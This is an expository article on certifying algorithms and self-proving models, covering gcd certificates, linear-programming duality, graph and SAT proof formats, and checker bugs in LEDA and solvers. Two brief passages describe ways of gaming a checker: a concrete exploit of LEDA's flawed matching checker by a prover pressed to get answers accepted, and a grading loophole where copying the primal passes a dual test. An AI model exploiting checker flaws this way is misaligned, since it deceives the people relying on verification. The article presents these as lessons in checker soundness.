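# Certifying algorithms and checkable certificates as domains for self-proving models

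## What a certificate is and what a self-proving model is

A certifying algorithm returns an answer with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a small separate program, called a checker, confirm the answer. Anyone who runs the checker can rely on the answer without trusting or understanding the program that found it. Similarly, a self-proving model is a learned model, such as a language model, that gives its answer with a proof that a fixed checker can test.

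*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. It became a principle of software design in the 1990s with LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph (a set of points, or vertices, joined by edges) and a drawing of it in which no two edges crossed. LEDA had reported that no such drawing existed. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the code contained a mistake that took the two developers some days to find. They concluded that a yes or no is not enough for a question this hard, and that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check.

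### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y and a certificate w. A program called the checker evaluates a fixed true-or-false condition W(x, y, w). McConnell and colleagues, who call a certificate a "witness", require the condition to be easy to evaluate. They also require a short, elementary proof that whenever the condition holds, y is a correct answer for x.

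They leave "easy" and "elementary" informal, and admit that whether an algorithm qualifies is partly a matter of taste. Still, the two demands together rule out some useless cases. If w is the complete record of the program's run and the condition is that the record is genuine, a simple interpreter can test the condition, but showing that a genuine record implies a right answer requires proving the whole program correct. If the condition is just "y is correct", there is nothing to prove, but evaluating the condition means solving the original problem again.

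The user only needs to understand the easy direction, that this particular w proves the answer correct for this particular x. That a certificate exists for every correct answer is often a deep theorem, and the user does not have to know why it holds.

Many algorithms promise a correct answer only when the input meets some precondition. Binary search, for instance, works only on a sorted list. McConnell and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of certifying algorithm:

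- A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input and proves either that the input violates the precondition or that the answer is correct, and the user learns which.
- An ordinarily certifying algorithm also halts on every input, but proves only that at least one of those two things is true. Binary search is an example, because it reads a few entries of the list and cannot notice that the others are out of order.
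- A weakly certifying algorithm gives the same proof as an ordinary one when it halts, but may run forever on an input that violates the precondition, as a program does that tries random assignments to a logical formula until one satisfies it.

Where every input is legal, the distinction disappears.

### A worked example: gcd(252, 198) = 18

The greatest common divisor, or gcd, of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder:

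252 = 1 × 198 + 54
198 = 3 × 54 + 36
54 = 1 × 36 + 18
36 = 2 × 18 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 18, is the answer. The extended algorithm also tracks how each remainder arises from the two inputs. Here 18 = 54 − 36, and 36 = 198 − 3 × 54, so 18 = 4 × 54 − 198. Since 54 = 252 − 198, this becomes 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The certificate is the pair of coefficients 4 and −5.

The checker receives the inputs 252 and 198, the answer 18 and the certificate (4, −5). It carries out two divisions and tests one equation:

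252 ÷ 18 = 14, with no remainder
198 ÷ 18 = 11, with no remainder
4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor, so the true gcd is at least 18. The equation shows that it is also at most 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. The true gcd therefore divides 18, so it cannot be larger than 18 and must equal 18.

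This argument holds however the coefficients were produced, so no choice of coefficients can get a wrong answer accepted. If a faulty program returned 9, both divisions would succeed, but no coefficients would give 9, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. If it returned 36, the coefficients 8 and −10 would satisfy the equation, but 36 does not divide 198. The checker must also test that the answer is nonnegative, as the proof in McConnell and colleagues requires. Without this test, it would accept −18, which divides both numbers and equals −4 × 252 + 5 × 198.

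An answer can have more than one valid certificate. Here the checker accepts 15 and −19 as well as 4 and −5. If it rejects, the user learns that the answer or the certificate is wrong, but not which. If it accepts, the user knows that the program was right about 252 and 198, but not that it will be right about other inputs.

### Self-proving models

Developers usually measure a learned model's accuracy as an average over many test questions. A score of 90% does not tell a user whether a particular answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models to address this problem in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their definition builds on interactive proofs, an idea from complexity theory dating from 1985.

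In an interactive proof, a prover sends an answer y for an input x. The checker, which this literature calls a verifier, then sends questions over one or more rounds, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. The checker may make random choices, and it has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The prover can be anything at all. It may have unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's code. Write F(x) for the correct answer. The checker must then satisfy two conditions:

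- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover with which, for every x, the checker accepts F(x) with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every x and every y other than F(x), the checker accepts y with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

*Lecture 12* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), from a set of MIT course notes, gives a standard example in which a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. Trying all relabellings is infeasible for large graphs, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. But the checker can secretly pick one of the two graphs at random, shuffle its labels, send the result to the prover and ask which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled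 graph contains no information about the choice, so any prover is right only half the time. One round has a soundness error of 1/2, and twenty independent rounds bring it below one in a million.

Completeness and soundness are properties of the checker, and no trained model appears in either. The model comes in with a third quantity, verifiability. Fix a checker and a distribution μ over inputs, such as the questions that users actually send. The verifiability of a model is

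Pr[the checker accepts the model's answer y to x],

where x is drawn from μ and the probability also covers the random choices of model and checker. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

Soundness holds for every input, while verifiability is an average over inputs. A person writes the checker by hand and proves its soundness from its code, once, before any model exists. Nobody can expect a trained model to match the honest prover on every input, so the definition requires only that it succeed often on typical ones. If users start to send unusual questions, verifiability can drop and the checker will reject more answers, but soundness is unaffected as long as the checker is fixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts self-proving models with prover–verifier games, which have mainly been used in training to make a model's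 outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. In a self-proving model, a hand-written checker examines each answer at the time of use.

High verifiability implies high accuracy. The checker accepts either a correct answer or a wrong one, and it accepts wrong ones with probability at most s. Therefore

Pr[accept] ≤ Pr[correct] + s × Pr[wrong] ≤ Pr[correct] + s.

The left-hand side is at least β, so the model is correct with probability at least β − s. For example, if β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, at least 95% of its answers are correct. The converse fails because a model can give a correct answer without being able to prove it. Amit and colleagues measured this gap in a small model trained on gcds.

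A small s limits how often the checker accepts a wrong answer, but a large share of the accepted answers can still be wrong. If a model is always wrong and s = 0.01, the checker accepts at most one answer in a hundred, and every answer it accepts is wrong. In general, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most s/β, which is small when s is small and the model usually succeeds. When s = 0, the checker accepts no wrong answers.

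Certificates fall into that last case. As Gozon and Tian point out, interaction gains nothing if the checker makes no random choices, because the prover can then work out all the questions beforehand and send every reply in one message. That message is the certificate w, and the checker evaluates W(x, y, w). A wrong answer has no certificate that passes, so s = 0, and completeness means that every correct answer has some certificate that does. The gcd checker above fits this description, and Amit and colleagues used the same two coefficients as the single message of their proof system. Since s = 0, a model's verifiability on gcds is a lower bound on its accuracy. In these terms, a certifying algorithm is an honest prover given as an explicit algorithm.

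### What to ask of a domain

Almost every domain has some kind of certificate. McConnell and colleagues proved that, given a formal proof of its correctness, every deterministic program has a weakly certifying counterpart that takes at most a constant factor longer. The certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and the full record of the run. But the checker must read the whole record, which takes about as long as running the program, and the construction needs the correctness proof that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. McConnell and colleagues concede that the method is not practical. The useful questions about a given domain are therefore about how good its certificates are.

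Several colleagues urged McConnell and his co-authors to admit only certificates whose length and checking time are polynomial in the length of the input. They declined because, for yes-or-no questions, this would leave only the problems in which both answers have short certificates (the class NP ∩ coNP). People already use certificates successfully outside that class, for instance to confirm optimal solutions of hard optimisation problems. Length matters more when the prover is a language model, because it has to produce the certificate token by token. Amit and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a number of training examples that grows with the square of the proof's length is enough.

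If the checker does as much work as the honest prover, the user might as well redo the computation. For the gcd, the checker needs two multiplications, an addition and two remainders, however large the inputs, while the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm can grow with the number of digits. Ideally, according to McConnell and colleagues, the checker's running time is proportional to the combined size of the input x, the output y and the certificate w.

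Certificates vary in how hard they are to find. The extended Euclidean algorithm produces its certificate with almost no extra computation. At the other extreme, a theorem provides an interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but the honest prover may need unlimited computing power. Completeness guarantees that such a prover exists but doesn't show how to build one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an intermediate case, doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the checker in nearly linear time. A trained model can be useful even when an honest prover is available. *Lecture 13* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), the notes to the next session of the MIT course, explains that the honest prover must handle the hardest inputs, while the model only has to handle typical ones and may need less computation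 to do so.

Users don't have to trust the prover, but they do have to trust the checker, the code that reads the input into it, the statement of the problem, and the hardware and software they run on. Together these form the trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for an accepted answer to be right. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) lists three things to prove about a checker: its code accepts exactly when the condition W holds, W implies a correct answer, and the data in the computer's memory correspond to the mathematical objects in the proof. A gcd checker could fail on the last point if its multiplications overflow, because the equation could then hold in the machine's arithmetic but be false for the actual numbers. The checker also needs its own copy of the input. McConnell and colleagues give the example of sorting, where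 a checker that only tests whether the output is in order would accept an ordered list of different items.

Checkers tend to be short. In LEDA, the program that finds a maximum matching (a largest possible set of edges, no two of which share a vertex) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The published checker was still wrong. Its certificate is a numbering of the vertices that gives an upper limit on the size of any matching, and the checker compares that limit with the number of edges in the answer. Alkassar and his co-authors found that it never tests whether those edges form a matching. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) instead describes the omission as a failure to test that the edges belong to the graph, and the code lacks that test too.

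The consequences of this gap depend on the prover. LEDA's own matching program had no tendency to exploit it, and the library's users found no errors in its graph algorithms for years. A prover under pressure to get its answers accepted could exploit it. In a graph with ten vertices, no matching has more than five edges. But if the prover numbers every vertex 1, which gives a valid but useless limit of ten, and lists any one edge ten times, the published checker accepts the list as a maximum matching. Soundness against every prover rules out such false acceptances, and a checker has it only if its code is correct.

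Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about the code itself, exposed the flaw. It reduces the trusted base but does not eliminate it. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, note that the verified matching checker is a manual translation of LEDA's C++ program, with a simpler representation of graphs. The proof covers the translation, so anyone who runs the original still has to trust that it behaves the same way.

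## Linear programming duality and graph algorithms

A certificate for an optimisation problem, like one for a greatest common divisor, has two parts. The first is a feasible solution, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints, which shows that the optimum is at least that good. The second shows that no better solution exists. In linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, the second part is a list of multipliers.

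### Multipliers that prove an optimum

Take the following linear program:

maximise 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The point (3, 1) satisfies every constraint and has the value 11. To prove that no feasible point does better, multiply the first constraint by 2, the second by 0 and the third by 1, and add them up:

2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1(x) ≤ 2 × 4 + 0 × 6 + 1 × 3
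3x + 2y ≤ 11

The certificate is the list of multipliers (2, 0, 1). The checker confirms that (3, 1) is feasible, that no multiplier is negative, that the combined left-hand side has coefficients at least as large as those of 3x + 2y, and that the combined right-hand side equals the value of 3x + 2y at (3, 1).

Other multipliers can give a valid but weaker bound. With (3, 0, 0) the sum is 3x + 3y ≤ 12, so 3x + 2y is at most 12. With (2, 0, 0) the sum is 2x + 2y ≤ 8. This gives no bound on 3x + 2y because the coefficient of x is less than 3, so the checker rejects these multipliers.

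Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original, or primal, program. Write the unknowns as a list x, the multipliers as a list u, and the constraint coefficients as a matrix A:

Primal: maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0
Dual: minimise b·u subject to Aᵀu ≥ c and u ≥ 0

Weak duality is the fact that every feasible u gives an upper bound on every feasible x. The proof takes two lines:

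c·x ≤ (Aᵀu)·x, because Aᵀu ≥ c and x ≥ 0
(Aᵀu)·x = u·(Ax) ≤ u·b, because Ax ≤ b and u ≥ 0

Strong duality guarantees that when both programs have feasible points, some feasible pair x and u has equal objective values. This theorem provides completeness and is much harder to prove than weak duality. The checker does little more than one pass over the nonzero entries of A, which is far less work than solving the program usually takes.

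A linear program may also have no feasible point. Farkas's lemma states that Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0 have no solution exactly when some u ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀu ≥ 0 and b·u < 0. For example, no nonnegative x and y satisfy both x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + 3y ≥ 13. The second constraint is equivalent to −3x − 3y ≤ −13, and adding 3 times the first constraint to it gives 3y ≤ −1. This is impossible because y is nonnegative, so the multipliers (3, 1) are a refutation certificate.

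In the remaining case, the objective can grow without limit. The certificate is a feasible point together with a direction d ≥ 0 for which Ad ≤ 0 and c·d > 0. For example, the point (0, 0) and the direction (1, 1) certify that x + y is unbounded subject to x − y ≤ 1, because every point (t, t) with t ≥ 0 is feasible and has value 2t.

These certificates would have exposed a failure that McConnell and colleagues report in version 4.2 of Mathematica, a program for mathematical computation. For the minimum of x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. For the maximum, it reported that the problem was unbounded. Neither answer could have come with a valid certificate, because a certificate for either must include a feasible point and none exists. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0 = 1, which proves infeasibility.

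### Shortest paths, flows and matchings

Many graph problems are linear programs in disguise, and their certificates are dual solutions. Consider the shortest paths from a start vertex s in a graph whose edges have direction and a positive cost. A program returns a number D(v) for each vertex v. McConnell and colleagues give three conditions that together prove every D(v) to be the true distance:

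- D(s) = 0.
- For every edge from u to v, D(v) is at most D(u) plus the edge's cost.
- Every vertex v other than s has an incoming edge for which this holds with equality.

The numbers D(v) are called potentials. Adding the inequalities along any path from s to v shows that D(v) is at most the cost of that path, which is weak duality again. The edges where equality holds include a path from s to v whose cost is exactly D(v).

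The argument depends on positive costs. Suppose an edge of cost 1 leads from s to u, and edges of cost 0 lead from u to v and from v to u. The true distance to u and v is 1, but setting every D to 0 also satisfies all three conditions, because u and v justify each other's values. To prevent this, the certificate includes an extra number for each vertex, which must increase along every zero-cost edge used as a justification.

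In a maximum-flow problem, each edge has a capacity, and the task is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink. Whatever enters an intermediate vertex must leave it. A cut is a set of vertices that contains the source but not the sink, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges leaving it. All the flow must cross these edges, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. If a program returns a flow and a cut of equal value, each proves the other optimal.

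For maximum matchings, the certificate is the vertex numbering that LEDA's faulty checker read. Its name is an odd-set cover. Every edge must either touch a vertex numbered 1 or join two vertices with the same number i ≥ 2. If nᵢ is the number of vertices numbered i, no matching has more edges than

n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where the brackets mean rounding down. Edges of a matching share no vertices, so at most n₁ of them can touch a vertex numbered 1. Each of the others uses up two vertices with the same number.

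The certificate needs numbers above 1 for some graphs, such as a triangle, whose largest matching has one edge. With only 0 and 1, at least two vertices would need a 1, so the best bound would be two. Numbering all three vertices 2 gives a bound of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1. In a bipartite graph, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, 0 and 1 are always enough, and the vertices numbered 1 form a vertex cover, a set that touches every edge.

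A dual solution can be short even when the dual program is very large. A spanning tree connects all the vertices of a graph without forming a cycle. The linear program for a minimum-weight spanning tree has a multiplier for every way of dividing the vertices into groups, and the number of divisions grows exponentially. For a graph with n vertices, McConnell and colleagues construct an optimal dual solution with at most n − 1 nonzero multipliers.

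### Certificates from structure

Other graph certificates come from theorems about structure. A program can prove that a graph is bipartite by colouring its vertices red and green so that every edge joins different colours. If the graph is not bipartite, the program can prove this by exhibiting a cycle with an odd number of edges, since colours cannot alternate around such a cycle. The standard algorithm spreads colours outward from a first vertex. To produce either certificate, it only needs to record which neighbour determined each vertex's colour. If two neighbours end up with the same colour, the recorded paths back from them, together with the edge between them, contain an odd cycle.

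A graph is planar if someone can draw it without crossing edges. Checking a drawing quickly for crossings is not trivial, so a better certificate lists the edges around each vertex in cyclic order. The checker uses these lists to trace the boundaries of the faces, which are the regions that the edges would enclose. McConnell and colleagues prove that for a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f traced faces, the lists describe a planar drawing exactly when n + f = m + 2.

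The certificate for a non-planar graph is a Kuratowski subgraph, which is a copy of K5 (five vertices, all joined to each other) or K3,3 (two groups of three vertices, with every vertex joined to the whole other group) in which paths may replace single edges. Counting faces shows that K5 is not planar. It has 10 edges, each face has at least three edges on its boundary, and each edge borders at most two faces, so a planar drawing would have at most six faces. Euler's formula, 5 − 10 + f = 2, would require seven.

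Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃. For perfect graphs, which are defined through colourings, the corresponding guarantee remained a conjecture for more than 40 years. During that time, certain subgraphs were known to prove a graph imperfect, but nobody knew whether every imperfect graph contained one.

### LEDA and verified checkers

In the planarity error of 1993, LEDA's program wrongly reported that a graph was non-planar. The program returned an embedding as a certificate when it found a graph planar, but only a bare "no" when it found one non-planar. After the error, Mehlhorn and Näher decided that it should also return a Kuratowski subgraph for each non-planar graph. Fast algorithms for finding one existed, but they found them too complicated to implement. According to McConnell and colleagues, Mehlhorn and Näher began with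 a simple method that goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar, until only a Kuratowski subgraph remains. This method took quadratic time, while the uncertified test took linear time. They later developed a linear-time certifying algorithm and made many of LEDA's other programs certifying.

Certificates also protect users from mistakes in an algorithm itself. McConnell and colleagues cite a published linear-time test of whether a graph stays connected after removing any two vertices. Two researchers implemented it decades later, found that it wrongly accepted some graphs, and corrected it.

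The gap in LEDA's matching checker showed that checkers need scrutiny too. In *Verification of Program Computations*, Rizkallah (2015) judged that the tools of the time could not verify implementations of complex algorithms in reasonable time. Certifying algorithms avoid this problem because it is enough to formally verify the small checker. Alkassar and colleagues had already done this for LEDA-style checkers.

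Researchers have since applied formal methods to the algorithms as well. By 2019 Abdulaziz and colleagues had largely finished verifying the blossom-shrinking algorithm, the standard method for maximum matchings. The Isabelle Graph Library, a collection of graph algorithms verified in the proof assistant Isabelle, lists a formal correctness proof by Abdulaziz from December 2024. Someone who runs a verified algorithm has less need for a certificate, but a user still needs a checker for a matching that a learned model proposes, because the algorithm's proof does not cover it.

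### Rounding errors and their repair

Linear programming solvers such as CPLEX and SoPlex normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits, so their dual solutions often fail an exact check. In the first example, (0, 2/3, 7/3) is another optimal list of multipliers, but 2/3 has no finite binary expansion. If a solver rounds it down to 0.666, the coefficient of y in the sum becomes 1.998 instead of 2, and an exact checker rejects the list.

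The checker could tolerate small errors, but then it might accept wrong answers. The effect of a small error in a coefficient depends on how large the variable it multiplies can be. If a coefficient falls short by 0.01, the bound is off by at most 0.02 when the variable is at most 2, but it can be off by 10,000 when the variable can reach a million.

One repair uses the solver's output only as a hint. Solvers also return a basis, which in this example amounts to two constraints that hold with equality at the optimum. The checker solves the resulting equations in exact fractions. With the first and third constraints, x + y = 4 and x = 3 give the point (3, 1), and matching the coefficients of 3x + 2y gives the multipliers 2 and 1. The point satisfies every constraint and neither multiplier is negative, so the basis proves optimality. With the first two constraints, the point is again (3, 1),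 but the multipliers are 7/2 and −1/2, and the negative multiplier invalidates the proof. McConnell and colleagues describe how an exact version of the simplex method can then continue from that basis.

The other repair accepts a slightly weaker bound. If each unknown xⱼ has a known upper limit hⱼ, every nonnegative list u gives the valid bound

c·x ≤ b·u + Σ hⱼ × max(0, cⱼ − (Aᵀu)ⱼ)

The last term multiplies each missing coefficient by the largest value its unknown can take. In the example, x is at most 3, and y is at most 2 because of the second constraint. The slightly wrong multipliers (1.99, 0, 1) give 2.99x + 1.99y ≤ 10.96. The missing 0.01x and 0.01y add at most 0.03 and 0.02, so the optimum is at most 11.01. McConnell and colleagues describe a similar repair for lower bounds on the travelling salesman problem, the search for a shortest round trip through a set of cities. They replace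 negative multipliers with zero, then raise others until every dual constraint holds.

If the data are whole numbers, a bound this close can prove that a solution is optimal. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) likewise separates finding a solution from checking it, for one problem from a public benchmark. A floating-point solver may suggest the solution, but the check uses the original coefficients and integer inequalities derived from weak duality.

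### Integer programs

Strong duality can fail when the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a matching in a triangle, let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding edge is in the matching and 0 otherwise. The constraints at the three vertices are a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. The linear program's maximum for a + b + c is 3/2, with all three unknowns equal to 1/2, while the best whole-number solution is 1. No multipliers can therefore prove a bound below 3/2. But adding the constraints and halving the result gives a + b + c ≤ 3/2, and since the left-hand side must be a whole number, it is at most 1. An odd-set cover uses the same rounding step.

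Solvers combine such rounding with branch and bound. They split the problem into a part where some unknown is at most k and a part where it is at least k + 1, solve the linear program for each part, and keep splitting. A part is finished when it is infeasible or its bound shows that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. VIPR, a file format for certificates of this process, records a sequence of inequalities. Each one follows from earlier ones by one of three rules:

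- Add nonnegative multiples of known inequalities.
- Round the right-hand side down when the left-hand side must be a whole number.
- Drop a case distinction: an inequality proved both for x ≤ k and for x ≥ k + 1 holds without either assumption.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used open-source solver that can now write VIPR certificates. The solver's exact mode does much of its computation in floating-point arithmetic, rounding every bound in the safe direction, and uses exact fractions where necessary. Users can check the certificates with a standard VIPR checker or with one that has been formally proven correct.

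The exact mode is much slower than SCIP's default mode. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, it solved 161 instances to optimality, compared with 342 for the default. On instances that at least one tested setting solved, it took about eleven times as long as the default. Part of the difference comes from features that the exact mode lacks. Hojny and colleagues estimate a slowdown of three to four times when those features are also switched off in the floating-point version. Writing and checking the certificate together take at most as long as the solving.

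The certificate also doesn't cover presolving, in which SCIP simplifies the problem before the search begins. The certificate proves that the solution is optimal for the simplified problem, but only that it is feasible for the original. Anyone who wants proof of optimality for the original must still trust the simplification, although a separate method can certify that step for some problems with 0–1 unknowns. A user must similarly trust an AI agent that rewrites an integer program to make it easier to solve. *RPX* (2026) removes that need with a certificate that directly relates the original program to the rewritten one and covers how to turn a solution of one into a solution of the other.

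Certificate length is a harder limit, because the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) studies a combinatorial problem about families of sets. Earlier researchers had estimated that a single run would produce a certificate of more than a terabyte, too large for the checker. Splitting the problem into 38 subproblems reduced the total to 14 gigabytes, which the checker processed in 1,970 seconds of computing time. These certificates cover the subproblems but not the claim that the 38 subproblems together make up the whole problem.

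Even so, certificates have revealed real errors in integer programming. In tests for *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), proofs in a related format for 0–1 problems showed that the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported solutions as optimal nine times, across four instances. They also revealed four wrong results from exact SCIP, whose exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming errors. The study came out a few months before SCIP 10.0.

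### Networks that predict dual solutions

A learned model could supply the multipliers instead of the solver. Linear programming suits this well because the repair formula above turns any nonnegative list of multipliers into a valid bound. Even with the multipliers (0, 0, 0), the formula gives an upper bound of 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13 on the example's optimum. A network with this formula built in may output loose bounds, but they will be valid apart from rounding errors.

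*Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) extends this to conic programs, a broader class of convex problems that includes linear ones. A neural network predicts some of the dual variables from the problem data. A projection layer moves them to the nearest permitted values (for a linear program, it could set negative multipliers to zero), and a completion step computes the remaining variables so that every dual constraint holds. Training adjusts the network's weights to tighten the bound, and it requires no solved examples because the bound can be computed directly from the prediction.

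The completion step works only for suitable problems. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for learning to schedule power generation at least cost, notes that dual-feasible points are easy to obtain when every unknown has finite limits, as in all the formulations it covers. *Optimization Learning* (2025) reports that dual networks were first developed for a convex approximation of the equations for alternating-current power grids. The original problem is non-convex, so the dual of the approximation still gives a valid bound on it, but even a perfect prediction may leave a gap.

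*Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) uses a network to produce guaranteed bounds for the task of finding the most probable configuration of a probabilistic model. The objective is a sum of many local terms, and optimising each term separately gives a bound on the optimum of the sum. The network tightens this bound by shifting amounts between terms. It subtracts from one term whatever it adds to another, so the sum stays the same and every prediction gives a valid bound.

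To be self-proving in a useful sense, such a network must output more than a valid bound. If its answer is "the optimum is at most 13", the checker accepts every time, and verifiability is 100% even if the network is poorly trained. Verifiability becomes informative when the answer is a solution and a claim about how close it is to the optimum. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses one network for feasible solutions and another for dual-feasible points, and the true optimum lies between their values. Verifiability could then mean the share of problems on which the two values differ by less than, say, 1%. The checker should recompute both values with safe rounding, so that the networks and their projection layers do not have to be trusted.

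### Language models as provers

Most tests of language models on linear programming have not required a certificate. In *DualSchool*, Klamkin, Deza and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models to write the dual program of small textbook problems, most with two to four unknowns. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the best score, 47.8%, on a set of problems with about two unknowns each. The seven models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so this score is a poor guide to current models.

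Klamkin and colleagues' work on grading has remained more useful. A common test solves the model's program and compares its optimal value with the correct one. By strong duality, the primal and the dual have the same optimal value, so a model can pass by copying the original problem. Klamkin and colleagues also found duals that passed despite missing a constraint, because the constraint didn't affect the optimal value. They compared the structure of the programs instead. Asking for multipliers avoids this problem, because the checker works with the original constraints and the model doesn't have to write the dual program.

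Test problems with known multipliers are easy to generate in any number. The generator in *A²utoLPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve linear programs, chooses the solution x, the multipliers λ and the matrix A first, then sets c = Aᵀλ and b = Ax. The primal and dual objective values both equal λ·(Ax), so the optimum is known without running a solver.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of graph certificates in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a network and asked for a maximum flow and a cut of equal capacity. The models could write and run code, had ten minutes for each case, and could submit only once. A deterministic checker tested every capacity, the balance at every vertex, and the cut. The largest version, Sol, succeeded on all six networks, and Terra and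 Luna succeeded on five each. In a second task, the models had to use a matching of equal size to certify a smallest vertex cover of a bipartite graph, and all three succeeded on all six cases.

Without tools, Sol and Terra each produced a valid flow certificate for only one of the six networks, a small one. Certificate size explains much of this. The certificate lists the flow on every edge, and five of the networks have between 5,000 and 24,704 edges, so a model without tools would have to write thousands of numbers without a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models failed to find a maximum flow or failed to write it down. With tools, a model can do both with a short program, and Shu and colleagues conclude that problems with known fast algorithms no longer distinguish between agents with tools.

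## Proofs that a formula has no solution

The certificates for flows, matchings and linear programs are about as long as the problem itself. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a given formula true, and only a yes answer has a certificate that short. The assignment itself is an existence witness, and the checker only has to evaluate the formula. A certificate for a no answer has to rule out all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables.

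SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, ¬x ∨ y means that x is false or y is true. Take these four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Trying every assignment works for two variables but not for the thousands or millions in practical formulas.

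### Reverse unit propagation

A refutation certificate for SAT is usually a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so is never true. Each new clause must pass a simple test, most commonly reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal of the new clause is false. If all but one of the literals in some existing clause are now false, the remaining one must be true. The checker repeats this step until every literal of some clause is false. This contradiction proves that the new clause follows from the existing ones.

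Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, refutes the four clauses in two steps:

Step 5 is the clause x. If x is false, y must be true to satisfy clause 1, but then neither literal of clause 2 is true. Step 6 is the empty clause. Since x must now be true, y must be true to satisfy clause 3, but then neither literal of clause 4 is true.

The proof can't skip step 5. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, and each original clause has two literals, so propagation would never start.

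The test suits modern solvers because it matches how they search. They guess values for some variables and propagate the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they learn a clause that excludes the guesses responsible. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts et al., 2026) notes that all such clauses pass the RUP test, so a solver can produce most of its certificate by writing down the clauses it learns. An older kind of certificate, the resolution proof, also records how each clause is derived. The website of the SAT Competition (2013), an annual contest between solvers, describes resolution proofs as fast to check but sometimes larger than the contest's 100 GB limit. According to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), every participant in the 2013 certified tracks chose a format based on RUP.

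### DRAT and LRAT

In 2014 the competition accepted only DRAT, a format that adds two kinds of step to RUP. The first deletes clauses that are no longer needed for checking the proof, because propagation slows down as the list of clauses grows. Deleting a clause removes a constraint, so it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The second is the RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) step, which can add a clause that does not follow from the formula. The step guarantees only that if the clauses had a satisfying assignment before, they still have one afterwards. Reaching the empty clause therefore still proves that the original formula has no solution.

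For example, let the formula be the single clause x ∨ y. The clause x does not follow from it, because x can be false if y is true. But no clause contains ¬x, so setting x to true cannot make any clause false. Adding x therefore preserves satisfiability.

A clause C passes the RAT test on one of its literals, ℓ, if, for every existing clause D that contains ¬ℓ, combining C with the rest of D gives a clause that passes the RUP test. Adding C then cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula but makes C false, changing ℓ to true makes C true and can falsify only clauses that contain ¬ℓ. For each such clause D, the combined clause follows from the formula, so it was true before the change. Every literal of C was false, so the true literal is in the rest of D, and D stays true. Solvers need such steps, for instance, to introduce new variables as abbreviations.

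A DRAT checker must search for the clauses that propagate at each step. An LRAT proof removes this search by listing them as hints:

5. x, with hints 1, 2
6. the empty clause, with hints 5, 3, 4

The checker goes through the hints in order. It confirms that each clause before the last forces a value and that the last one is false. The checker is simple enough to verify formally.

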